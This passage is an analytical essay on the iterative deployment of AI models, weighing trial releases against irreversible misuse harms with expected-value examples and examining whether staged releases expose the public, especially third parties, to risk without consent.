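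This objection predates modern AI. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States regulated hazards such as toxic chemicals and nuclear power. They list four reasons why trial and error works badly for environmental threats: a single policy can affect the whole planet, some damage is permanent, there are too many hazards to watch (including more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use), and feedback can be very slow. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate.

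### Which harms meet the conditions

| Case | Small? | Visible? | Repairable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Sexual deepfakes | For society, but not for the victim | Often not, if people share them privately | No |
| A large cyberattack | No | Usually, if it disrupts something | Partly |
| Help with a biological weapon | No | Perhaps not until the attack | No |
| Release of model weights | It depends on the model | Mostly not | No |

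Spam meets all three conditions fairly well. A few recipients may lose money permanently, but one batch does little damage and the developer can close the sender's account.

The harm from sexual deepfakes cannot be undone, because nobody can reliably delete every copy of an image. A developer could still learn about them from a small trial, since a few cases would be enough to show that the model needs a filter. Iterative deployment can therefore work for some irreversible harms, although it does not protect the first victims.

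Large cyberattacks are much harder to learn from than smaller ones, mainly because of the scale of the harm. An intruder who exploits a flaw in widely used software can reach thousands of organisations before they install a fix. Those organisations can restore many of their systems from backups, but they can't undo the theft of data.

If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, the developer might see only a series of questions that a biology student could have asked, months before anyone fell ill. Closing the account after an outbreak would not help the people already infected.

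Releasing a model's weights isn't itself misuse and may never lead to any, but it removes the developer's ability to correct later misuse and most of its ability to detect it. OpenAI says that decisions to share the weights of increasingly capable models should take into account how a malicious person could modify them, including by further training. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a general tension between the conditions that help society understand a new technology and those that help society control it. Open weights are an extreme case of this tension because outsiders can study a model most freely once its developer has lost control of it.

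### When one attacker is enough

In the earlier example, a full release was worth 100 units but had a 10% chance of a problem that would do 500 units of harm. The example assumed that a trial on 1% of users could cause only 1% of that harm. This is reasonable for spam, but not if one capable attacker can do all the damage.

Suppose that, if the problem exists, the trial has a 30% chance of admitting such an attacker, who causes the full loss. The developer then cancels the release. The other 70% of the time, the trial reveals nothing, the developer releases the model to everyone, and the attack happens later.

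| Outcome | Chance | Contribution if the loss is 500 | Contribution if the loss is 5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| There is no problem, and full release follows | 90% | 90% × 100 = 90 | 90% × 100 = 90 |
| An attacker strikes during the trial, and the developer cancels | 3% | 3% × −500 = −15 | 3% × −5,000 = −150 |
| The trial reveals nothing, and an attacker strikes after full release | 7% | 7% × −400 = −28 | 7% × −4,900 = −343 |
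| **Value of the trial plan** | **100%** | **47** | **−403** |

With the smaller loss, releasing at once is still worth 50, so the trial is slightly worse. With the larger loss, releasing at once is worth 100 − (10% × 5,000) = −400. Both plans are then far worse than not releasing the model, which is worth 0.

The trial is 3 units worse in both cases because it reveals the problem only by causing the disaster. This happens 3% of the time, and cancelling afterwards saves nothing and gives up a benefit of 100. Changing the size of the trial doesn't help. With the smaller loss, a trial large enough to be certain to admit an attacker would be worth only 40, and a tiny one would be worth almost exactly 50.

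This assumes the disaster can happen only once. If a full release would lead to further attacks, cancelling it would prevent them, which could make the trial worth running. Even then, a trial that led to a loss of 5,000 would be a terrible way to learn about misuse.

### The case for trial and error

Just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning from error in *Trial Without Error* (1979). He argued that people who demand a guarantee against error before each trial can't do anything new, and he thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable and get safer as people find and fix their faults, so a society that allows fewer trials leaves more errors uncorrected.

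Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, which means recovering from it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and what would prevent it, whereas resilience requires much less foresight but plenty of wealth, knowledge and organisation that people can apply to whatever problem arises.

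This argument works well for releasing a chatbot that might write spam but poorly for running a trial that might cause an epidemic, and Wildavsky left room for such exceptions. In his 1979 letter, he suggested guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they occur. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reviews his later book *Searching for Safety*, which recommends sampling the unknown "in small doses". According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

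Biological misuse is only partly predictable. Developers know what they fear and can block many of the relevant requests, but they have little idea how likely an attack is. Wildavsky's exception for the most dangerous evils is therefore a better reason for caution here than his point about predictable ones.

Short also doubts that trial and error deserves so much credit for making life safer. People discovered many hazards through scientific study and public health monitoring, and he thinks government prevention efforts made some of that monitoring possible.

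### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a more precise way to think about irreversible choices. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much it will be worth if left alone.

For example, suppose developing a valley is worth 10, while preserving it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so someone who must choose now should develop the valley. If they can wait until they learn what preservation is worth, half the time they will develop the valley and get 10, and half the time they will preserve it and get 18, for an average of 14. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than developing now, minus whatever income they lose in the meantime. If they have already built on the valley, they get the information too late to use it.

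Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. *Quasi-Option Value* (1987) explains that this value can be positive even when the overall benefit of preservation is negative, so waiting isn't always best.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. If people could learn only by developing some of the land, they would have a reason to start developing it.

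### Slower or faster adoption?

Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. It is therefore best to start with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage and add others as time passes without a disaster.

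In one illustration, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes an average of 20 years to arrive. The estimated chance of disaster falls only to about 13% after ten quiet years and to about 8% after twenty. The illustration also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it, and that the damage would be one to five times their output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

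Acemoglu and Lensman reach the surprising result that a more capable technology should spread more slowly when its potential damage is large. This is partly because they assume such a technology does more damage when people misuse it, and partly because a short delay matters less when the technology offers a long period of fast growth. They caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

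Gans calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", because society can discover the harm without adopting the technology. In his own model, people learn about harm only by using AI.

Suppose, for example, that AI produces 100 units of benefit in each of two periods, with a 20% chance that it also causes 500 units of harm in each. The benefit and the expected harm cancel out in the first period, so the value of each plan depends on what happens in the second.

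| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt fully at once, worth 80 | Adopt halfway, worth 20 |
| In a laboratory that finds the harm half the time | Early adoption makes no difference, worth 40 | Wait for one period, worth 40 |

If society learns by using AI and can reverse course, full adoption reveals any harm and leaves an 80% chance of gaining another 100. If it can't reverse course, full adoption has an expected value of zero, because the 20% chance of getting stuck with a net loss of 400 cancels the expected gain. Adopting halfway is a compromise between learning and avoiding getting stuck. If society can learn in a laboratory instead, it doesn't have to take that risk, so it should wait.

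The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether people have to use AI to learn about its risks. Reversibility also matters, and Gans agrees that irreversible adoption can justify caution. In *The right way to regulate AI*, an Oman Observer article for general readers, he recommends running small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage and finding ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

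Developers can answer some questions about AI misuse in private, such as whether a model can help design a pathogen, but not others, such as how many people would ask it to. Gans points out that laboratory work is weakest when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, which is often true of misuse.

Neither model fits the case of a single attacker very well. Both assume that harm rises in proportion to adoption, so a small first step causes little damage. Both also treat irreversibility as being unable to stop using the technology. A developer can switch off a hosted AI model at any time, so its adoption is reversible even if an attack carried out with its help is not.

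A large enough harm also changes the result in Gans's model, even when adoption is reversible. With 500 units of harm per period, adopting AI in order to learn is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 33%. With 5,000 units, the chance must be below about 4%.

### Harms that a trial doesn't reveal

John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is mainly about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals people want, but one of its examples is about misuse. Someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, finds that it works, and shares the plans online. They never ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and other people eventually work out that it can.

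A trial of the generator would have gone perfectly, because the early users only wanted electricity. Wentworth argues that people don't learn which questions to ask about a design by testing it. Leaded petrol is a real example of slow feedback. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would not have revealed the damage to people's health, which became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

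Wentworth also describes a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers remove the messages, and the software fails silently instead. An AI developer could make the same mistake by rewarding staff for reducing the number of misuse cases on a dashboard. Staff could reduce that number by improving the safeguards, but also by making the classifier that detects misuse less sensitive.

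These examples show that iteration can fail, but not how often. Wentworth argues that researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails, because humanity will probably survive the others anyway, but this argument doesn't estimate how likely those failures are. In the generator example, the AI would have revealed the danger if anyone had asked, so a good red team could have found it before the plans went online.

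### Can developers learn without risking the disaster?

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that developers can learn about misuse before an attack succeeds. They can test their safeguards on a weaker model, study failed attacks, or give access only to vetted users. The table applies these ideas to the single attacker.

| Plan | Value if the loss is 500 | Value if the loss is 5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
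| Do not release | 0 | 0 |
| Release at once | 50 | −400 |
| Run the trial described above | 47 | −403 |
| Run the same trial, but half the attackers it admits fail visibly first | 54.5 | −328 |
| Try the safeguards on a weaker model, which reveals the problem 20% of the time | 58 | −302 |
| Admit only vetted users, permanently | 28.5 | 15 |

The last row assumes that vetted users produce only 30 units of benefit and that vetting leaves a 3% chance of admitting a capable attacker if the problem exists.

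Testing safeguards on a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7, limits the harm from errors because the model can't give an attacker the most dangerous help. But the test can't show what people would do with abilities the weaker model lacks. With a loss of 5,000, the test would have to reveal about 82% of problems for a wide release to be better than no release, and it is hard to see how a developer could confirm that it had.

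Near misses can be very informative. Morone and Woodhouse report that the accident at Three Mile Island revealed poor management and errors in maintenance, operation and design. Yet the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1% of what they receive from background sources in a year. Regulators could learn about serious faults without a public health disaster.

A near miss requires something to stop the attack after it has begun, and somebody to notice. In the example with the smaller loss, the trial would be better than releasing at once only if more than 20% of the attackers admitted to it failed visibly. With the larger loss, more than 2% would be enough, but the trial would still be far worse than not releasing, even if all of them failed. Near misses with AI are also harder to interpret than a damaged reactor. For example, the chikungunya request that Anthropic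 blocked doesn't show whether the person meant harm or could have carried out the work.

Vetting helps most if it is permanent. A developer that starts with vetted users and then releases the model to everyone only postpones the danger, because trustworthy early users reveal little about attackers. In the example, that plan is worth 49.7 with the smaller loss and about −400 with the larger one. With the larger loss, keeping the restriction is worth 15 and is the only plan in the table that is better than not releasing.

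That result depends on good vetting. If the chance of admitting an attacker rose from 3% to more than 6%, the restricted release would also be worse than no release. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on its first day, which is a reason to doubt that developers can keep the chance that low. Permanent restrictions also exclude many people with good uses for the model, so they make less sense when the potential loss is only 500.

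### When do small harms predict large ones?

A developer might instead release a model widely and treat small harms as warnings. This works best when the small and large harms have the same cause and differ mainly in scale. The criminal who used Claude Code to extort 17 organisations could have used much the same methods on a more important target, so the case was a useful warning about larger extortion campaigns.

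Developers can sometimes use the pattern of small harms to roughly forecast larger ones. Suppose a developer knows of 1,000 attacks that each cost at least $10,000, 100 that cost at least $100,000, and 10 that cost at least $1 million. If the pattern continues, the developer should expect about one that costs at least $10 million. But larger attacks may require a skill that smaller ones don't. The forecast would then be too high while attackers lack that skill, and could become far too low once a new model supplies it.

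A minor jailbreak can also be a warning about a serious one, if the same safeguard protects against both. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found was such a warning. To settle such a question, someone has to try the same technique on more dangerous requests, which testers can do in private.

Spam is a poor predictor of biological attacks because the people, skills, equipment and motives are all different. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic may also have no reason to attempt a small version first. In such cases, the absence of past attacks is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Ten years without an attack are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as about 26%.

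For hazards like these, Morone and Woodhouse recommend assuming the worst, limiting the possible damage in advance, and testing actively instead of waiting for experience. Their most encouraging example is research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists move genetic material from one organism to another. In the mid-1970s, people feared that it would create new epidemic diseases. By 1988, scientists had done thousands of experiments without any known health problems, and the burden of proof had shifted to the critics. Some observers still worried about moving from small laboratories to industrial vats.

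## Is the public being used as a test population without consent?

A trial can do society more good than harm and still wrong the people it harms. In February 2023, Sam Altman defended showing AI tools to the world "while still somewhat broken", saying OpenAI needed people's input to get them right. Microsoft had just given more than a million people in 169 countries a version of its Bing search engine that ran on OpenAI's technology. *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs* (Mims, 2023) described this as a massive experiment on the public. The psychologist Celeste Kidd told Mims it was like putting a chemical in the drinking water to find out whether it causes cancer.

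The objection has four premises:

1. A gradual release is an experiment.
2. It exposes people to risk.
3. Those people have not agreed to take part.
4. An experiment that puts people at risk needs their agreement or an equivalent protection.

If all four claims are true, a developer that releases a model gradually owes the people it exposes a choice or some substitute for one.

### Is a gradual release an experiment?

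*The Belmont Report*, written by a US commission in 1979, sets out three principles for research on human subjects. They are respect for persons, which normally requires consent; beneficence, which means avoiding harm and doing good; and justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. The report defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. Under this definition, a doctor who tries an experimental treatment on a patient isn't automatically doing research.

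By this standard, a company that launches a chatbot just to make money isn't doing research either. But a company that defends the launch as a way to learn about misuse comes much closer to doing research. OpenAI called an early stage of DALL-E 2 a "research preview", and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 partly to see how well its blocks on hacking requests worked. So developers can't easily reject the first premise without weakening their own safety argument. They could say they are only checking a product's quality, as a factory does, but the commission's general rule was that an activity with any element of research should undergo review to protect its subjects.

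Few companies have to arrange a review of consent procedures before a launch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that US federal funding for research usually requires such a review, but a company that pays for its own launch doesn't need that funding.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) gives a broader definition in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. In his view, introducing such a technology is a social experiment whatever the developer intends, because it will probably have consequences that nobody foresaw. Google Glass, a computer worn like glasses, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not.

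Defenders of gradual release can accept this and reply that people partly test every new technology by using it. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Mims that the public are guinea pigs, but that this doesn't mean the experiment shouldn't go ahead. Van de Poel also thinks society can't avoid such experiments, and wants people to run them deliberately and responsibly. But this doesn't make every way of testing on the public acceptable. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out to Mims that new drugs and vehicles are experiments too, yet they have to meet standards before companies can release them.

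Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that generative AI is an extreme case of unregulated experimentation, with no formal mechanism for considering possible harms. This is less true now that the EU's code of practice calls for evaluations before release and the US government tests some of the strongest models. But neither process is mainly about whether the people at risk have consented.

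Some philosophers doubt that the label "social experiment" is useful. Peterson (2017), in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, criticises three possible reasons for adopting it. A launch isn't wrong just because it meets a definition broad enough to cover most new gadgets. The narrower definition supports the objection better, because it applies to developers that say they are releasing a model in order to learn.

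### Does going slowly reduce the risk?

Releasing a powerful model creates some risk, but defenders of iterative deployment argue that a sudden full release would expose more people. They are usually right, since misuse tends to grow with the number of users.

However, limiting the number of users doesn't limit whom they can target. The 400 or so people who first got DALL-E 2 could have tried to make a picture of almost anyone, and one fraudster with a voice cloner can call thousands of strangers. Fewer attackers mean fewer victims on average, but everybody outside the trial is still exposed to misuse by its users.

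Developers can also learn about risks by testing a model before release. The first condition in van de Poel's framework is that no other reasonable way exists to learn about the risks. A red team could have shown xAI that Grok would undress people in photographs, so xAI can't justify the harm by saying that an even less careful launch would have been worse.

### Three groups of people

Whether people have agreed to take part depends on how a release affects them.

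| Group | What they have agreed to | How they can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Invited testers | The terms of a particular test | They can stop testing |
| Ordinary users | General terms of service | They can stop using the product, if they know it contains the model |
| Third parties | Nothing | Usually they can't |

Invited testers come closest to giving real consent, which the Belmont Report divides into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The companies in Project Glasswing knew they were getting an unusually dangerous model and had lawyers to read the contract. But even invited testers can have reason to complain, as the artists who tested Sora did.

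The consent of ordinary users is weaker. In a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, published in 2014, researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in users' feeds to see whether the mood of the users' own posts changed. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting the company's data policy. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, reject this kind of argument. They think consent requires telling people that they are in an experiment, explaining its nature and purpose, describing the foreseeable risks, and giving them a real chance to opt out. Typical licence agreements don't meet these requirements.

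Developers could easily fix much of this with a notice on first use explaining that the model is in a trial stage, that the company studies conversations for signs of misuse, and how long it keeps them. Opting out is harder to guarantee because, as Taylor points out, companies are building generative AI into the basic layers of other software.

Better notices would mostly protect users, but when someone misuses a model, the user is the one doing the harm. A pensioner who gets a call from a fraudster using a model has never seen the terms that the fraudster accepted. The women whom Grok users undressed in images had not agreed to anything either, nor had the families of the dead people shown in Sora 2's videos.

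Millar and Heppner give an example from another kind of AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking system to reduce the chance of erratic driving during tests. Uber's safety driver had at least taken a job in the experiment, but Herzberg had not agreed to take part.

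Consent is weakest for third parties. The developer can't identify them in advance because it doesn't know whom an attacker will target. They may not know the trial exists, and they can't leave it by closing an account. They may also get nothing from the model. The Belmont commission noted that in the 19th century poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burdens of research, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. A release that helps paying subscribers and harms people who have never used the product is unfair in much the same way.

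### Would medical rules protect third parties?

The rules for medical research, which critics often compare with AI, also do little for bystanders. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that US federal research rules mention only the duty to minimise risks to research subjects. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* gives the example of wearable sensors that record people near a participant. Those people don't meet the definition of a human subject, so a review board may never consider their rights.

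This gap in protection for non-participants exists even in studies that deliberately infect volunteers. Steel (2026) writes in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that current US standards set no specific limit on the risk such a study can impose on non-participants and don't require their consent. If OpenAI followed these standards, it would have to treat its testers much better but would have very few obligations to the people those testers defraud.

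Millar and Heppner's other two principles do more for bystanders. One is to keep the existing standard of care, so a company shouldn't remove a proven protection to test a new one. Uber broke this principle when it switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. An AI developer would break it by releasing an image editor without the filters its competitors already use, as xAI did. The other is to report harmful events, including those that affect people who never used the product.

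### Can a whole society consent?

The most common reply to the objection is that nobody can get individual consent from a whole society. Suppose a release could affect a million people, each of whom is 99.999% likely to agree. The chance that all of them agree is only about one in 22,000, so almost nothing could go ahead if consent had to be unanimous.

Steel argues that people don't have a general right to veto risks that others impose on them. For example, going for a drive slightly raises the risk to pedestrians, and staying at home slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. If both the pedestrians and the neighbour had a veto, a person could do neither.

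Van de Poel points out that when a technology is new, the facts people would need to give informed consent may not exist yet. This is especially true when a developer runs a trial to discover misuse it hasn't thought of.

Some harms also affect groups. In an unauthorised experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people debate their opinions, researchers posted AI-generated comments under false identities, some involving personal trauma. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the comments, suggests that such projects can harm a community as well as its members. Asking each reader for consent would not have addressed the damage to trust within the forum.

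These replies defeat the demand for everyone's individual consent, except when a system imitates a particular person. The developer can then require that person's consent before allowing the system to be used that way. OpenAI's Custom Voices, for example, requires a recorded statement from the speaker. For many deepfakes, then, developers can't claim that getting consent is impractical, as it is for most fraud and cyberattacks.

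For everything else, the fourth premise depends on equivalent protections. Van de Poel compared three codes of research ethics and adapted their requirements into 16 conditions for experimental technology. The table applies nine of them to the hosted models that companies released in stages in 2026.

| Condition | How far the 2026 releases met it |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Partly; companies tested heavily first, but private testers could have found some of the later problems |
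| Monitoring | Mostly, though companies published little of what they found |
| Ability to stop | Yes, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed |
| Deliberate, gradual expansion | Yes, but sometimes over only two weeks |
| The people affected are informed | Partly for users, hardly at all for third parties |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Mostly no; the US government's vetting was voluntary |
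| The people affected can influence the trial and withdraw | Users can leave, but third parties usually can't |
| Compensation for irreversible harm | No scheme known |

The releases do fairly well on the conditions meant to limit harm and badly on those meant to replace consent. Van de Poel doesn't intend the list as a checklist, and he allows stronger moral reasons to override a condition. But a developer that fails most of the consent conditions should be able to state those reasons.

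Steel offers developers a more lenient standard, arguing that people in a democracy decide together which risks to allow, so researchers who follow the law already have the community's permission. This argument works well for medicine, where legislators and regulators have debated the rules for decades, but less well for a new AI system, where the law may omit a risk only because legislators haven't considered it yet. Steel accepts that consulting the public adds more where democratic institutions work poorly.

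Defenders can also point out that withholding a model can harm people. Voice Engine restored a young patient's voice, and delaying it to protect people from fraud would also have delayed help for patients like her. Steel thinks that respect and empowerment can justify only small setbacks to health research. The harm from delay is a good reason not to demand a perfect process before any release, but it doesn't show that the developer should leave fraud victims to bear their losses alone so that the patient can benefit.

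### Lessons from police trials of facial recognition

Police forces have tested AI on passers-by more openly than most companies have. In *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, Yeung and Li examine trials of live facial recognition in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. The systems compared faces on camera with a watchlist. In London and South Wales the watchlists contained people the police were looking for, while in Berlin and Nice they contained volunteers.

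The trials suggest that notices are a poor substitute for consent. In the first few London trials, people could not avoid the cameras. Later, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face. In Berlin, stickers on the station floor marked which areas to avoid, but critics said ordinary passengers might still not realise they were part of the test. Even the volunteers did not know about all the data their transmitters collected.

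The trials also affected people who had done nothing wrong. London officers stopped people 27 times after an alert, and only 10 of the alerts were correct. One person they stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the Welsh trials had been unlawful, but it considered the question only because a campaigner, Edward Bridges, had sued. Steel's idea that obeying the law amounts to permission is less reassuring if nobody knows what the law requires until after the police have run the trial.

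The trials without consent produced worse evidence about accuracy than the Berlin trial, which used volunteers. The Berlin organisers knew when each volunteer walked past, so they could count the faces that the software missed. The police in London and Wales did not know how many wanted people had passed unnoticed. Unlike the Berlin trial, theirs could provide evidence about real arrests, but Yeung and Li found that evidence weak too.

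AI developers can use volunteers in a similar way. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok used their own photographs, so they didn't have to harm a stranger. A developer could test voice cloning the same way, or send AI-written scam messages to people who have agreed to receive them. Tests with volunteers can't show how many criminals will use a model, but they can answer many of the questions that come before that one.

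Yeung and Li also criticise the police for not defining success in advance. In Nice, the city called its trial a success even though one part relied on just eight volunteers. London's police adopted the technology permanently in January 2020 without referring to the findings of their own trials. Yeung and Li worry that tests like these become "show trials", which make a technology seem legitimate without informing the decision to use it.

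The lack of consent is harder to excuse when an AI developer has no rule for when to stop a deployment. The main justification for exposing people who haven't agreed is that society learns something important. A developer that doesn't look for misuse, or keeps its findings secret, imposes the risk without providing much of that benefit.

### What could stand in for consent?

Researchers who can't ask everyone for consent have several alternatives. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) suggests seeking consent from a group, publishing notices, or asking an independent ethics board to waive the requirement. For studies that infect volunteers, *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* also describes isolating participants until they are no longer contagious, or monitoring the surrounding area for infections.

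An AI trial can isolate its outputs instead of its users. For example, a developer could let testers make videos but not download or share them. This would protect third parties from most deepfakes, but the developer would learn little about what people do with the videos. This kind of trial therefore makes sense as a first stage.

Public notice takes little effort, and it helps if people can act on it. When OpenAI warned banks to stop using voices as proof of identity, the banks could change their procedures. An individual can do much less about a notice that a new model might improve phishing emails.

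Independent review could give people some of the protection they can't get for themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that wants to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions must first get a regulator to approve its plan. Yeung and Li want such plans to state a test's purpose and its measures of success. The EU rule applies only to listed uses, such as some kinds of biometric identification, so it wouldn't cover most chatbot launches.

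Reviewers should also hear from likely victims. US rules for emergency medical research require researchers to consult the community when patients can't consent, for example because they are unconscious. The researchers have to consider what people say but don't have to follow it. AI companies rarely do even that much. *Going public* (2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute report based on interviews with 12 practitioners and experts, found that companies involved the public only occasionally and without consistent standards.

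Incident reporting matters most after the launch. Millar and Heppner suggest that companies could publish data on harmful events, or agree to halt a test if harms pass a certain level. People without an account must be able to report misuse. The reporting system would probably work better if a public body ran it, because someone harmed by a cloned voice often can't tell which company's system made the recording.

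Compensating people harmed by a trial can be affordable. In the earlier example, a perfect trial of a model with a serious problem did only 5 units of harm, compared with a net loss of 400 from a full release. Paying the victims in full would shift their loss to the developer without increasing the total. If nobody can trace the harm to one developer, all developers could pay into a common fund. But money does little to make up for sexual deepfakes and can't make up for a death, so compensation can't justify a trial that risks an epidemic.

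Finally, the people at risk could have a right to get a trial stopped. Giving this right to every individual would again let any one person block a deployment, and a competitor could abuse it. It would be better to give the right to a body that represents likely victims, can see the developer's misuse reports, and can demand a pause when harm passes a published threshold. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate persuaded OpenAI to stop Sora 2 from depicting him, and this body could do the same for people who have no estate to represent them.
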